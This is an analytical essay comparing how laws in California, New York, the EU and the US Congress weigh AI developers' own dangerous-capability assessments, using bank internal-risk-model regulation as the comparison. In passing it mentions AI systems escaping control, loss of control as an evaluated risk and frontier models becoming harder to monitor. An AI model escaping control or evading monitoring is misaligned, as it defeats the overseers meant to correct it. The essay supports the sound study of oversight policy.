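A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could cause large-scale harm or give serious help to someone trying to cause it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) cites one that Anthropic ran on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026. The trial measured how much the model helps people with virology protocols, the written procedures for laboratory work. One group used a version of the model without its usual safety filters, another used an older Claude model, and a third had no AI help. Removing the filters shows what the model is able to do, including things it would normally refuse. The difference between the groups' results is called the "uplift".

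A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which risks it tests for and what it does at each level of risk. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the "High" level for biological risk if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training create a known biological threat. OpenAI commits not to release such a model until its leadership, advised by an internal safety group, judges the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI may relax its requirements, under certain conditions, if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

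An uplift trial corresponds roughly to a bank's estimate of the probability of default (PD), and the AI developer's framework corresponds to the formula that converts the estimate into a requirement. In banking, the Basel Committee wrote the formula. An AI developer produces both the estimate and the formula, so a law that accepted its framework as written would give it more control over its own requirements than banks ever got.

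### Duties and rights

The law requires a taxpayer who fills in her own tax return to assess herself, but it gives her no right to have the result accepted. If the tax office disagrees with her figures, it can send her a larger bill.

The same test works for AI. Suppose a developer concludes that its new model would be little help in making a bioweapon, and a regulator who has seen the same evidence concludes that it would be a great help. What the regulator can do next shows how much standing the developer's assessment has:

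| Grade of standing | What the developer does | What the regulator can do about a conclusion it thinks is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to publish | Discloses its assessment | Act only if the disclosure is missing or misleading |
| Duty to follow its own framework | Does what its framework promises | Penalise a broken promise, but not a weak one |
| Presumption of compliance | Follows a recognised standard | Show that the developer broke the law despite following the standard |
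| Replacement of the regulator's judgement | Applies a method the law accepts | Take a formal step, such as revoking an approval, before its own view counts |

When a bank has permission to use its own risk model, its estimate of the probability of default goes into the capital formula. A supervisor who disagrees with the estimate has to impose an add-on or revoke the permission to make the capital requirement reflect her own view.

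The grades measure how much legal weight a developer's assessment carries, not how strict the law is. If no law states how safe a model must be, the developer decides in practice whether its model is safe enough. That judgement has no legal protection, so a legislature could add a safety standard without taking away any right.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they review their safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively internally. Developers also publish a report with each new model, and the large ones send the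 state a summary of the risks from internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

SB 53 requires developers to publish their own frameworks and follow them, but Delaney and colleagues point out that it sets no minimum standard for what a framework must promise. Suppose a framework promises not to release any model that raises volunteers' scores on a virology task by more than 20%. If the developer releases one that raises them by 25%, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. If the developer first changes the limit to 30%, and publishes the change and a justification within 30 days, it has complied. The developer may not lie about the 25%, because the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but SB 53 gives the state no power to block the release.

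New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 1 January 2027, has nearly the same text. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also forbade releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law omits this ban, which would have let a court compare the developer's assessment with a standard the developer had not written. Illinois has also enacted a law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank comparison of the three states.

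One argument for leaving so much to developers is that regulators know too little to write good rules. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, partly accept this argument. They assume that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules, and they recommend starting with broad principles, such as a requirement that models be safe. But they want regulators and third parties to check closely whether developers meet those principles, and they expect the rules to become more specific over time. SB 53 does not fit this recommendation well, because it requires developers to keep their promises but contains no general principle against which the state could find those promises inadequate.

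### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" to evaluate the model and to assess and mitigate that risk. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

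A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Delaney and colleagues note that AI companies contributed extensively to it and that it binds only the developers who sign it. Signatories write a framework, decide when a risk becomes unacceptable, and determine whether each model is below that level. Developers who do not sign must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means.

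Following the Code helps a developer demonstrate compliance but does not create a presumption of compliance. Article 55 reserves that presumption for developers who follow a European harmonised standard, a technical standard that the EU's standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Developers may rely on the Code until such a standard is published. If the standard closely resembles the Code, developers will gain the presumption for what they were already doing, without any change to the Act.

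Even then, the Commission would not have to accept a developer's conclusion that its model is safe. It can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern", it can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Unlike a bank supervisor, the Commission does not first have to withdraw or change a permission.

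The EU rules are weaker than California's in one respect. SB 53 explicitly covers models that a developer uses only internally, while Delaney and colleagues find that the AI Act leaves unclear whether Article 55 covers them too. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview for about six weeks before the company announced it, so an assessment made just before release may come after some of the risk has already arisen.

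### The EU's internal-control route

The closest equivalent in AI law to a bank's permission to use its own risk models applies to other products. The EU AI Act classes some uses of AI as high-risk, such as selecting job applicants, marking exams and deciding who gets credit. For most of these uses, the company that sells the system assesses its own compliance without an outside body, a procedure called internal control. The company checks its quality management and technical documentation against the Act, signs a declaration that the system complies, and attaches the CE mark, which allows it to sell the system throughout the EU. Biometric systems, such as those for recognising faces, need an outside assessment unless the company has fully followed recognised standards.

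The company's assessment replaces the regulator's when a system goes on sale, but it carries much less weight afterwards. A national authority that has reason to think a system is dangerous can investigate it and order the company to fix or withdraw it, even if the system complies with the Act.

A company can also conclude that its system is not high-risk, for example because the system performs only a narrow procedural task. It then has to document its reasoning, but most of the high-risk rules no longer apply unless an authority disagrees. A bank, by contrast, cannot use its risk model to exempt itself from the capital rules.

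Self-assessment is easier to end under the AI Act than under the bank rules, where ending the IRB approach would require new legislation. The Commission can require outside assessment for any of the listed uses through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object. Before doing so, it must consider how well internal control has worked and whether there are enough qualified assessors.

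The Act originally set these rules to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, and the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, supported a new date of December 2027 for the listed uses. Internal control does not test whether a model could help make a bioweapon, so it gives no standing to the evaluations that frontier developers run for that purpose.

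### American practice without a statute

Congress has not passed a law on frontier models, but the government already influences when companies release them. In 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank. The framework for these reviews, Executive Order 14409, is formally voluntary. In August five senators criticised the administration's "opaque standards" for judging a model's risk, according to a press release from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's office, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026).

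This arrangement gives a developer's own tests no defined standing. They may persuade officials, but no rule makes a good result sufficient. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has also given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

### The bills in Congress

Hashim and colleagues compare three proposals, none of which had become law by early December 2026. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes the draft that Anthropic circulated. The four differ as follows:

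| Proposal | Who would test | Who could block a release | On what proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised by Rep. Lori Trahan | Independent verification organisations | The government | That the model is dangerous, with no binding federal safety standards to apply |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft of 2 December | Government evaluators working inside the company | The Secretary of Commerce | That the model seems unacceptably dangerous |
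| MONITOR Act, which Sen. Adam Schiff announced on 3 December | Independent verification organisations | The government, by withholding approval | None, since the developer needs approval first |
| Anthropic's draft | Registered evaluators, whom the developer may pay | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks it to | A foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people |

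The SAFE AI Act would rely the least on developers' own assessments. Government staff would test a model before the company used it internally and before release, and the model would have to meet government standards. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs, one of the bill's three sponsors, argues that "no industry gets to police itself." A coalition of advocacy groups had asked Senate leaders for something similar in a September letter (ARI and others, 2026), which calls for binding government standards and mandatory, independent audits. But most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start. Until then, the government would have an emergency power to halt a model, but developers would otherwise continue to rely on their own assessments.

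In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) reports that a September draft by Senate negotiators would impose a duty of care, meaning a legal duty to take reasonable precautions, and would override state AI laws. Under a duty of care, a developer's evaluation is usually evidence that it was careful, but a court can still decide that the evaluation was not good enough.

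### A licence for the verifier

The original July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) separates compliance with a framework from the framework's adequacy. Every large developer would hire an outside auditor each year to check that it had complied with its own framework. For developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, a licensed verifier would also judge whether the framework and safeguards were adequate, meaning that the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. A government official would set minimum requirements for all frameworks. The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation per day, according to the summary by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026).

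The verifier's licence resembles a bank's permission more closely than anything the developer would hold. To get one, a verifier would submit its benchmarks and methods to the Commerce Department, which would have to find them adequate and find the verifier independent of the AI industry. The department would have to revoke the licence if it found that new technology had made the verifier's methods obsolete. It would also have to do so if it found that models the verifier had verified had inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

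This is firmer than the Basel text, under which supervisors only "reconsider" the eligibility of a bank that does not correct its failings. But revocation is compulsory only after the department makes one of these findings, so an official who wanted to avoid revoking a licence could delay the finding.

Licensed verifiers have some support in the industry. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026) reports that a senior OpenAI executive endorsed compulsory outside reviews. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a supporter argues against having the government run the tests, because adequate tests do not exist yet and a licensed sector would attract people to develop them. That may be true, but if nobody can tell when a model has been tested enough, the Commerce Department will struggle to judge whether a verifier's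 methods are adequate.

### Anthropic's draft

Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft AI bill in October 2026. The bill would require outside evaluators to assess developers' models and to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. A developer could pay its evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. But evaluators would not need a licence. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, who expects evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.

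The draft would make a developer's own assessment hard to override, though it would not formally accept it. A developer that judged its model safe could release it, and the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to intervene. The court would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

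The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose that after all the tests, there is still a one-in-three chance that a model could seriously help someone make a bioweapon. A regulator who has to be satisfied that the model is safe would refuse to approve it, but a court that has to be convinced that the model is dangerous would probably allow it on the same evidence, and the developer's opinion would prevail.

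A reasonable argument for involving a court is that an official who can stop a release alone can misuse that power to punish a company. Hashim believes that Anthropic wrote the draft to protect itself after the executive branch had targeted it, and the senators' complaint about opaque standards gives the worry about misuse some support. But a court could guard against abuse by reviewing the department's decision after the department had acted, without having to judge the science afresh while the model stayed on sale.

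The draft would also be hard to change. It would override state laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act, stop states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, and give the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or for safe models. Only Congress could then tighten the rules. Pierson described this kind of rule, which makes it harder for later officials to undo an earlier choice. Hashim does consider the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security and on AI systems that escape control.

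Anthropic has said that the wording on state laws in its draft bill was "not precise enough" and that it will rewrite it. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, who described the draft as the company's policy ideas translated into legislative language and shared with a few congressional offices. He added that it leaves out some of what Anthropic wants.

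### Which provisions resemble a bank's permission

With a bank's permission, the supervisor approves the bank's method in advance, the bank's own figures determine what the law requires of it, and the supervisor has to take a formal step to override them. No AI provision has all three features:

| Provision | Does the regulator approve the method first? | Does the firm's result affect what the law requires of it? | Is there a formal obstacle to overriding the result? |
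|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's permission | Yes | Yes | Yes, the permission |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No | Yes, through the firm's own framework | These laws give no power to override it |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | No | Partly | No |
| EU internal control | No | Yes, until an authority intervenes | No |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Yes, but the verifier's method | Partly | No, the verifier judges for itself |
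| SAFE AI Act and MONITOR Act | No | No, the government decides | No |
| Anthropic's draft | No | Yes, by default | Yes, a court case |

The licence that the MONITOR Act would require would let a company release a model, but it would not make the regulator accept the company's own measurement of the model's risk. It is therefore close to the opposite of a bank's permission to use its own risk model. EU internal control and Anthropic's draft are the closest matches to that permission, but neither has a regulator check the firm's method before relying on it. Many banks' estimates were too low even though their methods had passed that check.

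California's and New York's laws don't give developers a right to self-assessment, but they can create the same temptation as such a right. If a developer's tests show that a model has crossed a threshold in its framework, the law requires the developer to apply the safeguards it promised. If the model tests just below the threshold, the developer avoids the expense of those safeguards. A developer under SB 53 therefore has a reason to prefer a low result, as the German banks did, and it can also choose the threshold.

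## What an AI developer would lose if its own assessment stopped counting

A bank that loses permission to use its own model switches to the regulator's risk weights. That can be expensive, but the bank can calculate the cost in advance and keep lending. An AI developer has no official figure to switch to if a regulator rejects its evaluation. The regulator might have to choose between accepting the assessment anyway and stopping the release until someone produces a better one.

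Developers could face this under the EU AI Act or the bills in Congress that would let the government block a model, but not under California's or New York's laws.

### Why dangerous capabilities have no standardised approach

Regulators could write risk weights for mortgages because banks had been recording defaults for decades. There is no such record of attacks with AI-designed bioweapons. Evaluations measure what a model knows or can help people do, and someone then has to judge what the result means for the risk of an attack.

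In February 2026 the developer of Claude reported that its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model is low (Anthropic, 2026). But passing these tests does not show that the risk is high. The company also supported a large laboratory trial, which gave ambiguous results. A regulator who rejected a developer's conclusion based on evidence like this could not replace it with a better number.

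But she could assume that the model is dangerous and require the matching safeguards. Anthropic did this with its own model in May 2025, when it applied stricter protections against biological and chemical misuse because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. The protections include classifiers, filters that check users' requests and the model's answers. Anthropic judged the burden reasonable. Assuming danger is the nearest thing in AI to the standardised approach, because it is cruder and more cautious than a detailed assessment but available immediately.

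Assuming that a model is dangerous works only where developers know how to build the required safeguards. Developers of more capable models might have to protect them from theft by the best-resourced governments. Anthropic cites a report in which RAND, a research organisation, found that this level of security is not currently possible. If the required safeguard does not exist, assuming that the model is dangerous means stopping it.

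### Six months or four weeks

A hypothetical example shows how much a ready replacement matters. All the figures in it are invented.

Suppose a developer's new model would earn $500 million a month, and the same customers would otherwise pay $300 million a month for its older model. Each month of delay then costs the developer $200 million. A regulator rejects the developer's assessment of the new model, but the model later passes the test that replaces it. If outside experts need six months to design and run that test, the delay costs $1.2 billion. If the government has a four-week test ready, the delay costs slightly less than $200 million.

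If the model is already on sale, the developer also loses 30% of its customers to rivals during a six-month suspension, or 5% during a four-week one. Those customers stay away for a year after the model returns.

Delaying an unreleased model costs the public too, but only a tenth of what it costs the developer, because nobody depends on the model yet. Withdrawing a model that millions of people use costs the public six-tenths of what it costs the developer, because businesses have built products on it. The regulator expects accepting the assessment unchecked to cause $500 million of harm, based on a 1% chance of a $50 billion disaster. She intervenes if intervening would cost the public less than that.

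| Model | Re-evaluation | Cost to the developer | Cost to the public | Regulator's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet released | Four weeks | $185 million | $19 million | Order the test |
| Not yet released | Six months | $1.2 billion | $120 million | Order the evaluation |
| Used by millions | Four weeks | $485 million | $291 million | Order the test |
| Used by millions | Six months | $3.0 billion | $1.8 billion | Accept the assessment |

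A six-month delay to the unreleased model would be very expensive for the developer, but the regulator could still realistically impose it. Regulators hesitate to raise a bank's capital requirement sharply because borrowers and depositors would also be hurt. When few outsiders would share a developer's loss, a regulator can credibly threaten a large one, which gives the developer a strong reason to get its assessment right.

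Having a fallback test ready changes the regulator's decision only when an AI model is already in wide use. Without one, the regulator leaves a doubtful assessment of that model in place, as a bank supervisor might leave a doubtful risk model in place. A law that lets regulators act before release therefore needs a fallback standard less urgently than a law that relies on recalls.

These results depend on the assumed shares. If the public's loss from delaying the unreleased model for six months were more than 42% of the developer's loss, the regulator would accept that assessment too. The public's loss might be that large if the model would greatly speed up medical research. But a dangerous model can do more harm once millions of people have access to it, which would give the regulator a stronger reason to withdraw it.

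A model held back for six months could also be outdated by the time it passed its evaluation. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days. The developer might abandon the delayed model and submit its successor, which would need its own evaluation. The developer would lose less if rivals had to pass the same evaluation, since customers would have fewer alternatives.

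Anthropic's recent behaviour fits the distinction between new and existing models. The company has postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. It has also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety work, while its current models remain available (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Chief executive Dario Amodei may extend the delay if progress on safety and security is unsatisfactory (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company has also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

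A leading developer can evidently withstand a delay of several weeks. But Anthropic chose the length of this delay and can end it when it likes, so the episode gives little evidence of how a developer would respond to a delay that a regulator imposed.

### The cliff in Anthropic's own framework

The best evidence on how an abrupt penalty affects AI evaluations comes from one that a developer set for itself. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing development and release if a model reached a new danger threshold before the matching safeguards were ready.

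Holden Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025 and led the rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy. He writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that as models approached the higher thresholds, the company knew it could be "extremely damaging" to declare that a model had crossed one, because the policy would then require Anthropic to pause or slow down alone. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the capabilities that would cross them, though he does not think the company made unreasonable judgments.

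The banks in the German loan data had a similar reason to report low risk, and they reported lower risk when their estimates counted. Karnofsky's account is weaker evidence, because it describes pressure rather than a measured bias, and because he was arguing to remove the commitment that caused the pressure. But an insider has little reason to invent pressure on his own company's risk assessments.

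Anthropic dropped the commitment in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. The policy gives a collective-action problem as the reason. If one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. In its announcement, Anthropic added that the evidence of risk was too ambiguous to persuade others, that the political climate was against regulation, and that it could not meet the higher safeguards alone.

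The company kept its existing safeguards and now separates what it will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It has promised a public report on its models' risks every three to six months. It would also still delay an extremely capable model in two situations:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It would then delay until it could argue strongly that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer had a significant lead.
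- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. It would then delay until its own protections were at least as good.

In the first case, Anthropic could lose its lead by delaying but would not have to fall behind. In the second, it would fall behind only rivals that had also made sacrifices for safety. Both limits make the promise easier to keep than the old one, and both depend on Anthropic's own assessment of its rivals.

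Critics disagree about how much the change matters. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that the old policy let the company lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross a threshold without equivalent ones. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, but they think dropping the commitment makes the company more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also worry that other developers will copy the retreat but not the new reports. On balance, they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep.

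Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, is harsher. He argues that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on, though he also credits the company for admitting the change in advance. He quotes Oliver Habryka, a longstanding critic, who recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. In the comments on Karnofsky's post, critics argue that a company has not committed to anything if it can change the commitment at any time. Karnofsky replies that he always expected a new kind of policy to change fundamentally, and that he has seen few specifics about who promised what to whom.

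The critics are right that the old commitment was weak, because a firm could remove the penalty as it got close to incurring it. Karnofsky is also right that a penalty distorts the assessment when the firm that would incur it does the measuring. Having someone else judge whether the threshold has been crossed would remedy both problems. Anthropic itself recommends that, across the industry, third parties decide which developers' safety arguments are adequate.

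No bank could rewrite the capital formula this way. According to its list of versions, Anthropic had revised its policy three more times by 26 May 2026, about three months after version 3.0. Under a law like California's, a developer can weaken the requirements that a threshold would trigger before its models reach that threshold.

The capital cliff therefore carries over to AI only if a law, not the developer, sets the consequence of a rejected assessment, replacing the assessment takes months, and the public shares much of the loss. A widely used model with no replacement test ready meets the last two conditions. With a new model, the public usually does not share much of the loss.

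### How quickly evaluations lose their value

Banks could use a credit model for years after building it. AI developers have also spent money on assessing their own risks by building collections of tests, hiring evaluation staff, paying for laboratory trials and commissioning outside testers. This sunk investment would entrench self-assessment only if the assets kept their value and had no other use.

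The tests lose their value quickly. Gomez and colleagues compare three kinds of checks that an internal audit department could make at an AI developer:

| What auditors check | How fast the assurance goes out of date | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The model's capabilities and filters | Fast | Models change, and users find new ways around safeguards |
| Security, monitoring and access controls | Moderately | These systems change more slowly than models |
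| Decision-making and board oversight | Slowly | Companies seldom change who has authority |

These are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, but Anthropic's experience supports those about testing models. In 2024 the company stopped specifying its evaluations in advance, partly because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. It also found that studies of biological risk take so long that more powerful models are available by the time the studies finish. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) quotes Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, as saying that methods for assessing risk were not keeping up with capabilities.

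If a set of tests lost half its value with each major release, and releases came every 110 days, the tests would retain about 10% of their value after a year. A bank model that loses value evenly over ten years would retain 90%. The halving is an assumption, but even a much slower decline would leave a developer with little to protect after two or three years.

Other investments last longer but are useful for more than self-assessment. Evaluation staff could work for outside testers or help the developer improve its models. Filters that block bioweapons requests prevent misuse no matter who decides they are necessary, and good security protects the company's trade secrets. A developer would want most of these even if a regulator ignored its assessments, just as German banks would still have to maintain much of their modelling for accounting.

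Internal audit of this kind, the asset most likely to last, barely exists yet. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone currently checks developers' overall governance or their compliance with their own frameworks. If the law required a large audit department solely for self-assessment, developers would have a more durable investment to defend. Even then, the banking cases suggest they would defend it for its future savings rather than its past cost.

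Sunk investment therefore explains entrenchment even less well in AI than in banking. But the rapid ageing of tests causes a different problem. On the same assumption, a fallback test that a government built and left alone for a year would also be nearly worthless. The standardised approach to bank capital needs revision too, but a risk weight does not become useless when banks issue a new kind of mortgage.

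An old test would probably err by classing almost every new model as possibly dangerous, since harmless models may also be able to answer its questions. That is tolerable in a fallback if the result triggers affordable safeguards, but not if it triggers a ban, because regulators would then be under pressure to ignore the result.

Keeping tests current would be easier for people who already know the model. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that companies accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's. Anthropic has begun working with them, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026). If a regulator rejected a company's assessment, an embedded evaluator would not have to spend the first weeks arranging access and learning how the model works. This could shorten the six months in the example, if the evaluator is independent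 enough to disagree with the company.

### A price between acceptance and prohibition

Amodei's earlier proposal, from June 2026, would have supplied a fallback if a developer's own assessment stopped counting. As The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026) describes it, outside testers would examine powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that speeds up the others. The government could block a model that failed. But a regulator unsure about a borderline result would still have to choose between a full release and none.

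Suppose the regulator in the example instead chooses a restricted release. She lets the widely used model stay on sale while experts re-evaluate it, but makes the developer block all advanced biology questions. If this costs 5% of the model's revenue, the developer loses $150 million over six months instead of $3.0 billion. If the public's loss is again six-tenths of the developer's, it falls from $1.8 billion to $90 million. The regulator can then justify acting on her doubts if the block prevents more than $90 million of the $500 million in expected harm.

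Like a capital add-on, the restriction gives the regulator less reason to determine whether the assessment was right. She would need to set a deadline for the re-evaluation and tighten the restriction if the developer obstructs it.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a more elaborate scheme that borrows directly from the Basel rules. It calls for "safety buffers" for the models that developers use inside their own companies. A riskier or less thoroughly tested model would need more safeguards, such as network isolation, limits on tool use, slower deployment and more independent audits. Three measures would determine how extensive the safeguards must be.

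The first is a measure of how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

Compute at risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach are scores between 0 and 1, relative to the industry's most autonomous and most widely deployed models, respectively. A model with 100 units of compute, an autonomy of 0.8 and a reach of 0.5 scores 40 (100 × 0.8 × 0.5). Another measure is how consistently the model behaves safely under attack or in unfamiliar situations.

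The remaining measure counts the hours that experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, weighted by their independence and their access to the model. The access weights below are Mehta's illustrative values, and the independence weights are invented:

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Counted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's staff with full access | 1,000 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 500 |
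| Outsiders with ordinary customer access | 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 200 |
| Outsiders with full access | 1,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1,000 |

A developer could earn five times as much credit for the same outside testing by giving the testers full access. Current practice offers no such reward. The drawback is that hours measure only effort, so poor testing would count as much as good testing of the same length.

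The scheme also recreates the problem of banks' internal models. If the developer persuades the regulator that the model's autonomy is 0.4 instead of 0.8, its compute at risk drops from 40 to 20. Mehta expects developers to try this and proposes an equivalent of the output floor, based on standard tables that any trained evaluator would apply in the same way. If the tables give 40 and the floor is 72.5%, as in banking, the developer's figure cannot go below 29. Developers would publish both figures, and outside auditors could check the scores.

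Under the proposal, requirements would normally adjust gradually, but a model that crossed a declared danger threshold would face tighter controls at once. That is sensible, since a gradual response to a sudden jump in capability could come too late. But developers would still be tempted to report results just below the threshold.

Mehta concedes that the measures are estimates based on other estimates and could give false assurance. He adds that a bank has a balance sheet to audit, while a developer has no comparable account of its models' capabilities. Central banks can also lend to a failing financial system, but no institution has an equivalent way to respond once an AI system has escaped control.

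Extra capital absorbs a bank's losses even if nobody finds the fault in its model, but extra testing protects the public only if the testers find the danger. Restrictions on what an AI model can reach are closer to capital, because they limit the damage even when the assessment is wrong. A graduated scheme could therefore make it easier to overrule developers, provided that it relies mostly on such restrictions and that they work against the risk in question. Blocking biology questions does little about a model that its own developer uses to automate AI research. Isolating that model would help, but it would slow the developer's research.

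## Governments' dependence on AI developers and rivalry between states

A regulator who doubts a developer's assessment needs someone who can retest the model and a government that will let her act on the result. Bank supervisors often lacked one or the other, because banks held the data and ministers wanted domestic banks to grow. AI regulators depend even more on the firms they oversee. Their governments are also harder to predict, since an administration may shield its AI industry from foreign rivals while punishing one of that industry's leading companies.

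### Too few disasters to test a forecast

A probability of default is a forecast that can eventually be checked against how many borrowers default. By making this comparison, Behn and colleagues showed that the safest German borrowers had defaulted nearly ten times as often as their banks predicted. A developer also makes a forecast when it judges that its model is unlikely to help anyone carry out a biological attack, but a regulator has no series of such attacks to compare it with.

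In each row of this invented example, the firm's estimate is too low:

| Event | Cases in a year | Firm's estimate | True risk | Events expected from the estimate | Events expected from the true risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A mortgage defaults | 100,000 | 0.5% | 1% | 500 | 1,000 |
| A large company defaults | 200 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| An AI model contributes to a disaster | 10 | 0.1% | 1% | 0.01 | 0.1 |

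Recessions make mortgage default figures harder to interpret, but a supervisor still sees hundreds of defaults every year. If an AI model's yearly risk of disaster is estimated at 1% but is really 10%, there is still a 90% chance of a year without a disaster, compared with 99% if the estimate is right. A disaster-free year is therefore almost no evidence about whether the estimate is right. To be 95% confident that the yearly risk per model is below 1%, the regulator would need about 300 model-years without a disaster. With ten models in use, that would take 30 years, but developers replace their models every few months.

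The Basel Committee dealt with a milder form of this problem by setting a fixed loss given default for loans to large companies. An AI regulator could likewise refuse to rely on any developer's estimate of a tiny probability, without proving a particular estimate wrong. The lack of observed outcomes protects self-assessment only if the regulator has to prove that the developer is wrong, as she would in court under Anthropic's draft bill.

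Experiments can make up for part of the missing record. An evaluator can send a model thousands of dangerous requests, whereas a bank supervisor cannot put borrowers through a recession to see who defaults. If a filter lets through one attempt in 1,000, 10,000 attempts will produce about ten failures, enough to reject a developer's claim of one in 10,000. But the evaluator cannot use these tests to measure how many people would try to misuse the model, or how many of them would then succeed in a laboratory.

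Smaller incidents are another source of evidence. On 9 October 2026, President Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). These reports could become AI's closest equivalent to banks' records of loan defaults, although a developer that looks harder for incidents will report more of them and may seem less safe. In December, the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

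### The British and American testing bodies

Britain's AI Security Institute, set up in 2023, is a directorate of the science and technology ministry. It tests the most advanced models before release, but only when developers agree. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the institute says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers. It wants to work with them on good practice that might later inform formal standards.

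Its American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is part of the Commerce Department. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts CAISSI's funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. Assuming each employee costs $250,000 a year, that would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing.

CAISSI has also struggled to keep a director. The government hired one in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute is now also acting director. By August, CAISSI had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and Congress was asking why.

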